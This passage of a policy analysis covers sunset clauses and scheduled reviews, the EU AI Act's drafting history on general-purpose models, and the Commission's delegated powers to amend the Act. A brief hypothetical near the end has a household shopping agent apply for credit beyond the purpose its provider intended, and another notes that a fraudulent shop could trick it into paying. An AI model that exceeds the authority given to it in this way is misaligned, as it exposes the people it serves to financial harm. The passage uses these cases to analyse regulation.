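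Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that legal certainty does not require laws to be permanent, in reply to the common objection that people cannot plan around a law that may disappear. A date announced in advance is easier to plan for than a sudden repeal. Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply to a limited group for a limited time so that a government can evaluate the results. Utah's prescription pilots are closer to experimental laws, since their agreements state the benchmarks beforehand.

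Each new deadline also gives lobbyists another opportunity. The American tax credit for research began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress extended it about 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. Firms that benefited had a strong reason to lobby for each extension, while the taxpayers who funded it had little reason to oppose one.

Legislators can also use sunset deadlines as leverage. In 2017 the leader of the Texas Senate held back a bill that would have renewed the state's Medical Board, in order to force a special session on unrelated measures. Two years later Texas legislators failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor kept it going with emergency powers. In neither case had legislators decided that the state should stop licensing doctors or plumbers.

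### Reviews that never happen

A mandatory review avoids accidental repeal, but agencies can neglect it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American programmes that routinely update their rules. They drew on a summary of agency reports to the first President Bush, suggestions from lawyers and officials, and government-wide initiatives, and found 32 candidates, 19 of them from environmental, health or safety agencies.

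The researchers first asked whether each initiative had happened and had changed the substance of rules. More than half failed this test. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had carried out any of them. They then looked for "planned adaptation", meaning a prior commitment to re-examine a policy and an organised effort to gather new evidence for the re-examination. Some programmes changed rules without studying their effects. NHTSA's was among those that studied effects without changing rules, as agency staff could not connect its evaluations of highway safety rules to any revision.

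Five programmes passed, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition. The search was informal and limited to the United States, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. The result does show that people do not always follow a review cycle written into policy.

The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years. The agency often ran late, and some reviews began only after opponents sued and courts ordered them. But the reviews changed what the standards measured as well as the limits. Early standards for particles measured all suspended matter, because officials worried about visible smoke. After studies linked smaller particles to disease, the agency switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress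 also paid for research timed to inform the next review.

In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided on the rule. Outsiders had usually imposed the arrangement. McCray and colleagues suggest that agencies resist because frequent revision makes rules harder to enforce, looks like weakness and uses up money they need for new rules. Regulated firms may also prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. Their strongest argument for scheduled review is that if everyone regards a decision as final, nobody has much reason to fund studies of whether it was right.

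### When nobody acts

These devices differ most in what happens if the responsible people do nothing.

| Device | Result of inaction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring law | Its duties end | People lose protection by accident |
| Expiring power | Officials cannot use it in new cases | A useful power lapses during a dispute over something else |
| Expiring exemption | The ordinary rule returns | A good product loses its permission |
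| Mandatory review | The rule continues unchanged | An outdated rule survives |

A drafter who expects a category change should therefore be wary of putting an expiry date on a protective duty, because the date stays fixed when the technology changes and legislators may miss it. Expiry dates suit exemptions and intrusive powers better, since their holders have a strong interest in seeking renewal and can be required to provide evidence. (The European Commission's five-year power to amend the AI Act's annexes renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it works more like a review.) For protective duties, reviews with their own budget and a deadline that courts can enforce have a better record.

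Utah's next deadline shows how an expiry date can affect more of the law than its drafters intended. Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) still repeals only the chapter on the office and the laboratory, on 1 July 2027. But since the 2025 rewrite, the permanent disclosure chapter has taken its basic definition of "artificial intelligence technology" from that chapter. If legislators let the office lapse without amending the disclosure chapter, the disclosure duties will remain but refer to a definition no longer in force, and the office will no longer be there to report to the legislature each year on such problems.

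## The EU AI Act before adoption: a draft sorted by purpose meets general-purpose models

Utah's legislators rewrote their definition of generative AI a year after adopting it, but in the European Union the technology changed category while lawmakers were still writing the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Between those dates, language models that could handle many kinds of tasks became a mass product, and the proposal had no category for them.

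Most EU laws need the agreement of both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Each decides on its own changes to the Commission's proposal, and negotiators then settle on a common text. The governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the chair, called the presidency, writes the Council's drafts.

### Risk classes and a list of techniques

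In its draft, the Commission sorted AI systems by intended use. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, marking exams or judging creditworthiness, were "high-risk", and their providers would have to meet requirements on training data, documentation and human oversight. Providers of chatbots would only have to disclose that users were dealing with AI, and most other systems would face no new requirements.

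A system's class depended mainly on its intended purpose, the use its provider intended and described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. EU product safety law often works this way because the maker of a product such as a pacemaker knows what it is for.

The Commission also had to define AI. Under its proposal, software counted as AI if it generated outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that humans had set, and if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I. The list covered machine learning, including deep learning; methods based on logic and stored knowledge, such as expert systems; and statistical methods, search and optimisation. The Commission expected techniques to change, so it asked for the power to amend the list by delegated act. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) presented the definition as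 being as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible.

### One model, many purposes

The same language model can write a birthday poem, summarise a patient's notes or rank job applicants. Under the Commission's proposal, writing the poem carries no duties, while ranking applicants is high-risk. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for general use and let users choose the task.

Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model. Because the firm chose the purpose, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to show that the training data were suitable and checked for bias. But the firm has never seen the data. The model's developer has, and could say it never intended the model for recruitment. The Commission had assumed that the company that builds an AI system also decides what it is for.

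The Commission could add new techniques to Annex I, but that power would not have helped with general-purpose models. Deep learning was on the list from the beginning, so ChatGPT clearly counted as AI under the 2021 wording. The draft's assumption that AI systems could be sorted by purpose was what failed, and it was in the main text, which only Parliament and the Council could change.

### The Council's repairs

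The member governments noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT's release. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a November 2021 progress report by the Slovenian presidency, describes AI that other companies build into their own systems while its original provider has little or no influence over whether they comply.

The Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a new article treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so the Act would not apply to them. A company that gave one a purpose and put it on the market would become its provider. This was consistent with the Commission's scheme, but a recruitment firm that built on a general-purpose model would have had all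 the duties and the model's developer none. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* criticised the exclusion.

The French presidency of the Council of the EU reversed the approach in May 2022. Its draft defined general-purpose AI systems and added articles to bring them under the Act. The Czech presidency finished the text, and member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later, and on 6 December ministers adopted the text as the Council's position.

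The Council of the EU's position, in a note of 25 November 2022, extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose. For these systems, "intended purpose" was to mean possible use. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the supervision of the member states. It would have 18 months from the Act taking effect to do this.

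A provider could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A company with millions of anonymous users would usually have such a reason, so a strict regulator could have rejected most exclusions. Under a lenient regulator, a line in the terms of use could have been enough to avoid the duties.

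The Council still defined a general-purpose system by its provider's intentions, as one intended for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions.

### Parliament's foundation models

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. After seeing ChatGPT spread for half a year, it proposed regulating the model itself, separately from the products that companies build on it. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) defined a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

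Parliament's draft would have required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their training data, document the models for companies that build on them and register them in an EU database. The Council had left the details to the Commission. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

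The duties applied regardless of how people used the model. The recruitment firm would still be responsible for its tool, but the company that held the training data would now be responsible for that data.

### The objection from France, Germany and Italy

In the final negotiations, Parliament and the Spanish presidency favoured a tiered approach, with stricter rules for the most powerful models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks come from applications.

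The three governments wanted what they called mandatory self-regulation. Developers would have to follow codes of conduct and publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. No penalties would apply at first, but lawmakers could add sanctions after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

Press coverage of the joint paper, such as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, reports the three governments' view that general rules for foundation models would run counter to the Act's technology-neutral approach, though the paper itself does not use the term "technology-neutral". The article also reports their worry that binding only the largest providers, which are mainly American, would make customers trust smaller European ones less. Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes the objection to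 pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

The commercial motive does not refute the argument, and the original design did support the governments' position. But the recruitment example weakens the claim that all risk lies in the application, because the bias may come from training data that only the model's developer can examine.

Nine days after Reuters reported the joint paper, the Spanish presidency also claimed neutrality, but for the opposite policy. In a Council of the EU note of 28 November 2023, it told the other governments that rules on general-purpose models would make the approach "technology-neutral". Koops had found years earlier that people use the term for several different aims. The objectors wanted rules on uses and none on the technology behind them, while Spain seems to have meant that the rules would cover any model with general abilities, however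 its developer had built it.

### The compromise and the final chapter

Spain's note combined Parliament's duties for models with the Council's idea that the Commission should keep the technical details up to date. Codes of practice, which the three objecting governments would have found familiar, became a way for developers to show compliance.

The draft presumed that a model posed systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. All general-purpose models would have needed evaluation. A system that people could use directly for a high-risk purpose would also have had to meet adapted high-risk requirements, much as in the Council's text.

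Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks (Council of the EU, *Artificial intelligence act*, 2023). The European Parliament (2024) approved the resulting text on 13 March 2024. The final version lowers the computing threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, and makes the number of business users one of several criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model. Evaluation is compulsory only for models with systemic risk. The negotiators dropped the adapted high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems.

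The resulting Chapter V requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. The final law includes the codes France, Germany and Italy wanted, but it also includes the two tiers they had opposed and lets the Commission fine providers.

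Chapter V applies to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition depends on what a model can do, a provider cannot avoid the chapter by announcing a narrow purpose. The Act also keeps the draft's purpose-based risk classes. If a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it now has a right to information from the model's developer.

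### Why the technique list went

Annex I was removed for reasons that had little to do with ChatGPT. Some governments questioned the power to amend it by delegated act as early as autumn 2021, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of comments from 17 member states. Delegated acts may change only non-essential parts of a law, and the definition of AI, which relied on Annex I, determines who must obey the Act.

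The list was also very broad. It included statistical methods and optimisation, so the definition could cover ordinary software that nobody thought of as AI. The Slovenian presidency narrowed the definition for this reason, and the Czech presidency deleted the annex. Parliament also dropped the list, but it wanted a wide definition that matched the work of international organisations and allowed for rapid technical change.

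| Text | What counts as AI | Who could update the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Software that uses a listed technique and produces certain outputs for human-defined objectives | The Commission, by amending the list |
| Council, December 2022 | A system with some autonomy that infers how to reach objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods | The legislators, though the Commission could specify technical details of the two methods |
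| Parliament, June 2023 | A machine-based system with some autonomy that produces outputs for explicit or implicit objectives | The legislators |
| Final Act, 2024 | A machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs | The legislators, though the Commission issues guidelines |

The final definition of an AI system keeps the Council's requirement that the system infer something and, like Parliament's version, names no techniques. It also drops the 2021 draft's assumption that humans define a system's objectives. The drawback is that a company with a borderline product has no list to consult and has to decide whether its software "infers", which lawyers can disagree about.

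### Did the general wording fail?

Schrepel (2026) uses this history in *Adaptive Regulation* to argue against "future-proof" laws. Broad language can cover new variations within a stable framework, Schrepel argues, but not a change that makes the framework's basic assumption false. ChatGPT was such a change because the draft classified systems by purpose, and no interpretation could make that work for a model that serves any purpose. Schrepel concludes that lawmakers had to replace the Act's architecture, and that they succeeded only because they had not yet adopted it.

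The drafts support the central claim. Slovenia, France, the Czech Republic and Parliament disagreed about what to do with general-purpose AI, but all of them wrote new provisions for it rather than relying on regulators to stretch the existing ones to cover it.

Other parts of Schrepel's account need correcting. The Council had already been working on the flaw for a year when ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not expose it, but the release made the problem urgent and probably persuaded lawmakers to regulate models directly. Schrepel also credits Parliament with Chapter V and its computing threshold, but Parliament's rules for foundation models contained no such threshold. It entered through the compromise that Spain proposed to the other governments. "Replacement" is also too strong a word for a chapter that stands beside the original risk classes. In an earlier piece for The Regulatory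 Review, *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, Schrepel wrote more accurately that policymakers had to "add" a layer.

The point about timing depends on which draft had become law. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could have added techniques and high-risk uses, but neither change would have imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The ban on certain practices and the disclosure duty for chatbots would still have applied to ChatGPT, so the law would still have been partly useful. The Council's 2022 text would have worked better because it already covered general-purpose systems and required the Commission to set their requirements. But those requirements would still have depended on a model's possible high-risk uses, so they would have missed other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.

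The researcher Ojanen reads the same history more favourably. Ojanen compared how EU institutions, industry and campaigners used the idea of neutrality, and found that they often treated "technology-neutral" and "future-proof" as the same thing. Industry groups used neutrality to argue against rules for general-purpose models. Ojanen argues that the broad definition and the specific rules on models together extended the Act's reach, and that the Act would have been badly outdated without those rules. On this view, a provision should be judged by whether it widens or narrows a law's coverage as technology changes.

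The record supports this for the model chapter, which imposed duties on companies that the 2021 proposal would have missed. The evidence for the definition is weaker. ChatGPT counted as AI under every draft, and today's leading models still use deep learning, so it is still untested whether the functional wording covers more than the list would have. Ojanen also lists the definition among the things the Commission can update by delegated act, but the Council and Parliament both removed the power to update it that way, and the final Act does not restore it.

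## The EU AI Act's powers to amend its annexes

Lawmakers took away the Commission's power to update the definition of AI but let it change many other parts of the AI Act by delegated act. Article 97 lists these powers. The current list, in the European Commission's *Article 97*, took effect on 27 July 2026 and names 14 paragraphs from ten articles. The table groups them by subject, with details from *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked.

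| Part of the Act | Can the Commission change it by delegated act? |
|---|---|
| Use cases in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses | Yes. It can add, modify or remove them (Article 7) |
| Conditions that exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class | Yes. It can add, modify or delete them (Article 6) |
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (Annex IV) | Yes (Article 11) |
| Procedures for assessing high-risk systems (Annexes VI and VII) | Yes. It can also require outside assessment for more Annex III systems (Article 43) |
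| Contents of the declaration that a system complies (Annex V) | Yes (Article 47) |
| Training compute threshold for general-purpose models | Yes (Article 51) |
| Criteria for designating models with systemic risk (Annex XIII) | Yes (Article 52) |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Annexes XI and XII) | Yes (Article 53) |
| Duties that overlap with product safety law | Yes, since 2026. It can limit them (Article 2) |
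| Codes for the bodies that assess AI systems (Annex XIV) | Yes, since 2026 (Article 30) |
| Definitions (Article 3) | No |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | No |
| Area headings in Annex III | No |
| Transparency duties, such as chatbot disclosure (Article 50) | No |

The definition of AI is in Article 3, so Ojanen was mistaken to list it among the things the Commission can update. Parliament and the Council had to pass a regulation this year to narrow another definition in Article 3, that of a "safety component".

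Most of the powers let the Commission amend lists, forms and numbers, so they suit parameter changes. A category change is more likely to cause trouble in the parts the Commission cannot amend, which set out what the Act covers, what it forbids and what people must be told about AI.

### How a delegated act takes effect

The Commission must consult experts from each member state before it adopts a delegated act. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Each has three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more months. An objection from either blocks the act. If both say early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner. A change therefore usually takes three to six months after the Commission adopts it, plus the time for drafting and consultation.

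Lawmakers granted most of these powers for five years from 1 August 2024, and the two newest for five years from 27 July 2026. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before each term ends. The term then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. For the older powers, the report is due by about the start of November 2028, and any opposition by about the start of May 2029. Parliament or the Council can also revoke a power at any time, but this does not undo delegated acts already in force.

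The Commission does not appear to have changed the AI Act's text by delegated act. The notice on the Act's consolidated version of 27 July 2026 attributes the marked changes to this year's amending law alone, and the compute threshold has not changed, although leading models now far exceed it. Under Article 51, the Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission itself judges when it is necessary.

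### What the Commission can add to Annex III

*High-risk AI systems*, a plain-language guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight area headings in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each heading contains specific uses; employment, for example, includes sorting job applications.

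According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the systems are for use in an area the annex already lists. Their risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must also equal or exceed the risk from systems already on the list. The Commission can therefore add a new kind of hiring tool, but it cannot add a ninth area.

Article 7 gives eleven criteria for judging the risk, including how independently the system acts and whether a person can override it, how easily its effects can be reversed, whether the people affected can opt out, and how well other EU laws already protect them. The criterion on independent action is useful for regulating agents because it lets the Commission treat autonomy as a reason for listing a use, but it applies only if the use fits a heading.

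The Commission can remove a use if the systems no longer pose significant risks and if the removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

*Article 6*, as published by the European Commission, exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a human assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Commission may add an exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, but must delete one if it has similar evidence that the exemption endangers protection.

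### Yearly and four-yearly reviews

According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess once a year whether to amend the Annex III list and the prohibited practices in Article 5, and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. This duty lasts as long as the delegated powers do, so the yearly reviews would end if Parliament or the Council let those powers expire.

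By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also evaluate whether Annex III needs new or broader headings and whether the transparency duties should cover more systems. A general review of the Act is due by 2 August 2029 and then every four years. The Commission can also propose an amendment before any of these dates if it thinks one is necessary. These rules are the same as in 2024, according to *Article 112*, a reference page that compares the wording with the official text.

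The Commission's first yearly report reached the Council on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to its cover note, the European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026) concerns the need to revise the two lists. A Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026), describes the report as covering the legal framework, the method and the contributions received. The Commission had held a consultation on high-risk AI in 2025. One section dealt with whether the lists needed amending, according to *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, a page from AFME, a trade association for financial firms.

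Parliament voted on a broad amendment to the Act 27 days after the report arrived. The amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5 but left the uses in Annex III unchanged. The bill had been under discussion for six months by then, so the review probably had little influence on it.

The Commission is also gathering evidence outside these reviews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Article 112 requires the AI Office to develop a method for judging when a new kind of system belongs on one of the lists, but sets no deadline.

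### An agent that shops for a household

Suppose a family uses an AI agent to buy household supplies. The agent tracks what is running out, compares shops, places orders and pays with a stored card up to a monthly limit. It sometimes buys the wrong things, and a fraudulent shop could trick it into paying for goods that never arrive.

This agent matches no use in Annex III. The nearest heading is essential services, but the uses listed there involve others judging people, such as a lender rating their creditworthiness. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. Article 6 required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification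 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out for comment only in May.

The Commission could try to add a use under the essential services heading. It might argue that a household depends on its electricity, insurance and bank account, and that an agent choosing among providers affects the household's access to them. The new use would cover an agent that changes a household's energy supplier but not one that orders shoes.

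The Commission would also have to show that the agent poses at least as great a risk as, for example, credit scoring. The agent's independence and the vulnerability of an elderly user who can't easily check its purchases are reasons to list it. But the family can switch the agent off, can return many goods, and already has rights under EU consumer and payment law. For ordinary shopping, the Commission would probably fail this test as well.

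Even then, a listing might not settle the matter, because classification depends on the purpose the provider states. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* makes that purpose one of the two things to establish before classifying a system. A company could sell a general household assistant and leave the family to connect a bank card. A general-purpose agent would then create the same difficulty that general-purpose models created for the 2021 draft.

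Parliament and the Council can also cover the agent by adding a new heading to Annex III or requiring agents to identify themselves to the shops they deal with. For the model inside the agent, the Commission could change what documentation model developers must give companies building agents, or update the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, which already include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These changes would put duties on the model's developer, which may not be the company that sells the agent.

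The dates in the table assume that work began on 1 December 2026. The dates for delegated acts include only the three-month objection period, with no time for drafting. The dates for legislation assume it would take as long as this year's amendment, which entered into force a little over eight months after it was proposed.

| Route | Who decides | Which purchases or companies it covers | Earliest date |
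|---|---|---|---|
| New use under an existing heading | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Purchases of essential services at most | March 2028 |
| New heading, proposed at once | Parliament and the Council | All household purchases, if they choose | Law in August 2027, duties from December 2027 |
| New heading, proposed after the 2028 evaluation | Parliament and the Council | The same | April 2029 |
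| Duty to disclose the agent to shops | Parliament and the Council | Any agent that buys things | August 2027 |
| New documentation rules or systemic risk criteria | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The developer of the underlying model | March 2027 |

If the Commission waited for the 2028 evaluation and lawmakers then took as long as they did on the original Act, the new heading would arrive in late 2031.

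The lighter procedure is slower than full legislation here because of when the rules start. Article 7 is in the part of the Act on high-risk classification, which lawmakers postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, except for the duty to issue guidelines. On the plain wording, the Commission cannot use Article 7 before then. The power has formally existed since August 2024, so more than three years of its first five-year term will have passed before the Commission can update the list. The amending law does not explain why the power to correct the list was postponed along with the duties, and this may have been an oversight.

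The transition rules also affect the family's agent. High-risk systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027 have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly after that date. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) If the Commission listed household agents in 2029, an agent on sale since 2027 could stay exempt until its design changed significantly. One launched in 2028 would have to comply when the listing took effect, unless the Commission set a later date. Companies update agents often, so few agents would stay exempt for long, but companies could dispute which updates are significant.

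### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), this year's amendment to the Act, shows how quickly full legislation can move when there is a deadline. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026), and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 8 July and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

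Lawmakers postponed those rules by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, lawmakers postponed the rules because the European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards that would tell companies how to comply, other guidance was late too, and some countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. The Commission proposed the high-risk rules in April 2021, so they will be more than six and a half years old when the first companies have to follow them.

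The delay shows a weakness in leaving technical detail to standards. Doing so keeps the Act's wording general and lets engineers update the details, but the Act's duties are hard to apply until the standards exist. Lawmakers could have let the duties start on time with whatever guidance was ready, but they decided this was not worth the extra cost to companies.

The omnibus also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which the Commission could not have done by delegated act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and the other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), just over a year after the Commission proposed the omnibus.

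These prohibitions apply to selling a system for making such material. They also apply to selling a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A company therefore cannot avoid the ban by describing its product as a general tool. The recitals suggest measures such as filters, training the model to refuse, and monitoring for abuse, and set the current state of the art as the standard for them, so the required safeguards rise as safety techniques improve. Lawmakers could use the same structure for agents, with a duty that applies when a harmful action is a foreseeable result of how the agent works, whatever its provider says it is for.

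In the rest of the omnibus, lawmakers both removed and added powers for the Commission. It can no longer use implementing acts to approve codes of practice for general-purpose models or for labelling AI-generated content. Lawmakers thought this approval unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission can still set binding rules on labelling if it finds the labelling code inadequate. It also lost the power to impose a single template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

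Opening the whole Act to amendment had other effects. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation by delegated act, to apply by 2 August 2028. A delegated act to add one use to Annex III would have a narrower subject, so it would not give anyone an opportunity to weaken an unrelated duty.

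The omnibus may help with supervising agents. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed. If the developer of a leading model sells its own shopping agent, the Office will supervise both the model and the agent, while national authorities will supervise an agent that a small firm builds on someone else's model.

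### A code that names agentic AI

The omnibus also added Annex XIV, which mentions "Agentic AI" by name. It contains 22 codes for notified bodies, usually private testing companies or laboratories, that assess high-risk systems before sale. A national authority must designate these bodies, and they use the codes in their applications to specify which systems they are competent to assess.

Eleven codes refer to product laws and three to biometric systems. The other eight describe technologies, including expert systems, image-processing systems, and generative AI. The last of these, AIH 0401, covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". It is a catch-all, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry for factories making unlisted chemicals.

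Suppose a manufacturer sells an infusion pump with an AI agent that adjusts the dose. To assess the pump, a notified body needs the codes for both medical devices and the technology, so the authority has to be satisfied that the body understands both. The technology's code does not change the manufacturer's obligations, and the agent must meet the same requirements on risk management, data and human oversight as any other high-risk system.

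AIH 0401 brings no new system under the AI Act, unlike the residual entry in the chemical convention, which brings a factory under inspection. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently involve notified bodies. The family's shopping agent is neither a biometric system nor a regulated product, so no notified body will assess it and it needs no code.

The wording of AIH 0401 may also cause confusion. Most agents run on general-purpose models, which have their own code, AIH 0301. An authority could read AIH 0401 as covering every agent, because the entry mentions them, or only agents that no other code covers. A notified body that applied for the wrong code might have to apply again. The Commission can fix this easily, since it may add, withdraw or move codes by delegated act in response to technical progress. If agents become common in medical devices, it can give them their own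 code.

Lawmakers can therefore update Annex XIV well, but it determines only who checks a system. They noticed agents early enough to name them in 2026, but did so in this annex, which matters least to the public.

### Eight digital laws compared

Schrepel has tried to measure how well EU laws can adapt. The study scores the AI Act and seven other digital laws from 2022 to 2024, including the Digital Services Act and the Data Act, on 14 criteria. These fall under four questions, which follow a law through its life:

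- Can officials observe how the law performs in practice?
- Does the law say which observations should lead to a change?
- Does it set out a procedure for making the change?
- Do its institutions learn from the results?

Schrepel finds many adaptive elements in the eight laws, from delegated acts to review clauses, but concludes that their drafters still assumed technology develops predictably. The AI Act fits this description. It does well on observation, with yearly reports, and on procedure, with a full process for delegated acts, but it is weaker on what should prompt a change. Most reviews follow a fixed schedule, and the Act does not oblige anyone to reconsider the headings in Annex III when a new kind of system appears. The rules on general-purpose models are better in this respect, because a panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model at any time.

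Such a score is limited because it measures only the mechanisms in a law's text. Article 7 counts as a way to update the list even though the Commission cannot yet use it. The review clause also counts, although the first yearly report took almost 22 months. McCray and colleagues found the same gap in American agencies, which promised regular reviews that nobody could confirm. A fuller comparison would also record how often officials used each mechanism and how long they took.

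Schrepel also cites *Agentic AI: An EU AI Act Paradigm Shift?*, a 2025 paper by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo. They argue that agents make classification by intended purpose even less stable, because a system that chooses its own steps can go beyond the purpose its provider intended. For example, the shopping agent's provider may intend it to buy groceries, but if the cheapest offer comes with a store credit account, the agent might apply for credit on the family's behalf.

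### Delegation and elected bodies

The main objection to delegated acts is that officials, rather than elected representatives, decide who has to obey the law. Adding a use to Annex III can impose expensive duties on an entire industry, and companies that breach them can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Delegation is therefore limited to the non-essential parts of a law, the limit at issue in the 2021 dispute over the definition of AI. Schrepel warns that a law officials can change at will gives companies little certainty and may lead to arbitrary enforcement.

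Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, but blocking one is difficult. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those who vote, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against blocking. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, whereas it needs only 15 governments to pass a law the Commission has proposed. Neither can amend a delegated act, so a member who accepts most of it must still accept or reject the whole. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single government's objection is enough to send a proposed change to a vote of all members.

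The limit to existing headings answers much of this objection, because Parliament and the Council decided which areas of life the high-risk rules may cover and the Commission only fills in the uses. The tests in Article 7 also give companies some certainty about what the Commission must prove before it lists their product. However, the Commission cannot list products outside all eight areas, such as agents that do household errands, without new legislation.

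Supporters of the limit can fairly cite the omnibus as proof that legislation need not be slow, but it is a favourable case. Lawmakers had a fixed deadline, and the most urgent part of the bill relieved companies of duties. A bill that put new duties on the makers of popular agents would have no such deadline and would probably meet more industry resistance.

The Commission can also use delegated acts to reduce duties, which raises the same democratic concern. Under the new power in Article 2, it can limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal protection. Officials will have to judge whether two sets of rules protect people equally, which is often a matter of opinion. Lawmakers barred any reduction in the overall level of protection and gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt the first of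 these acts.

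## AI agents under standards written for earlier systems

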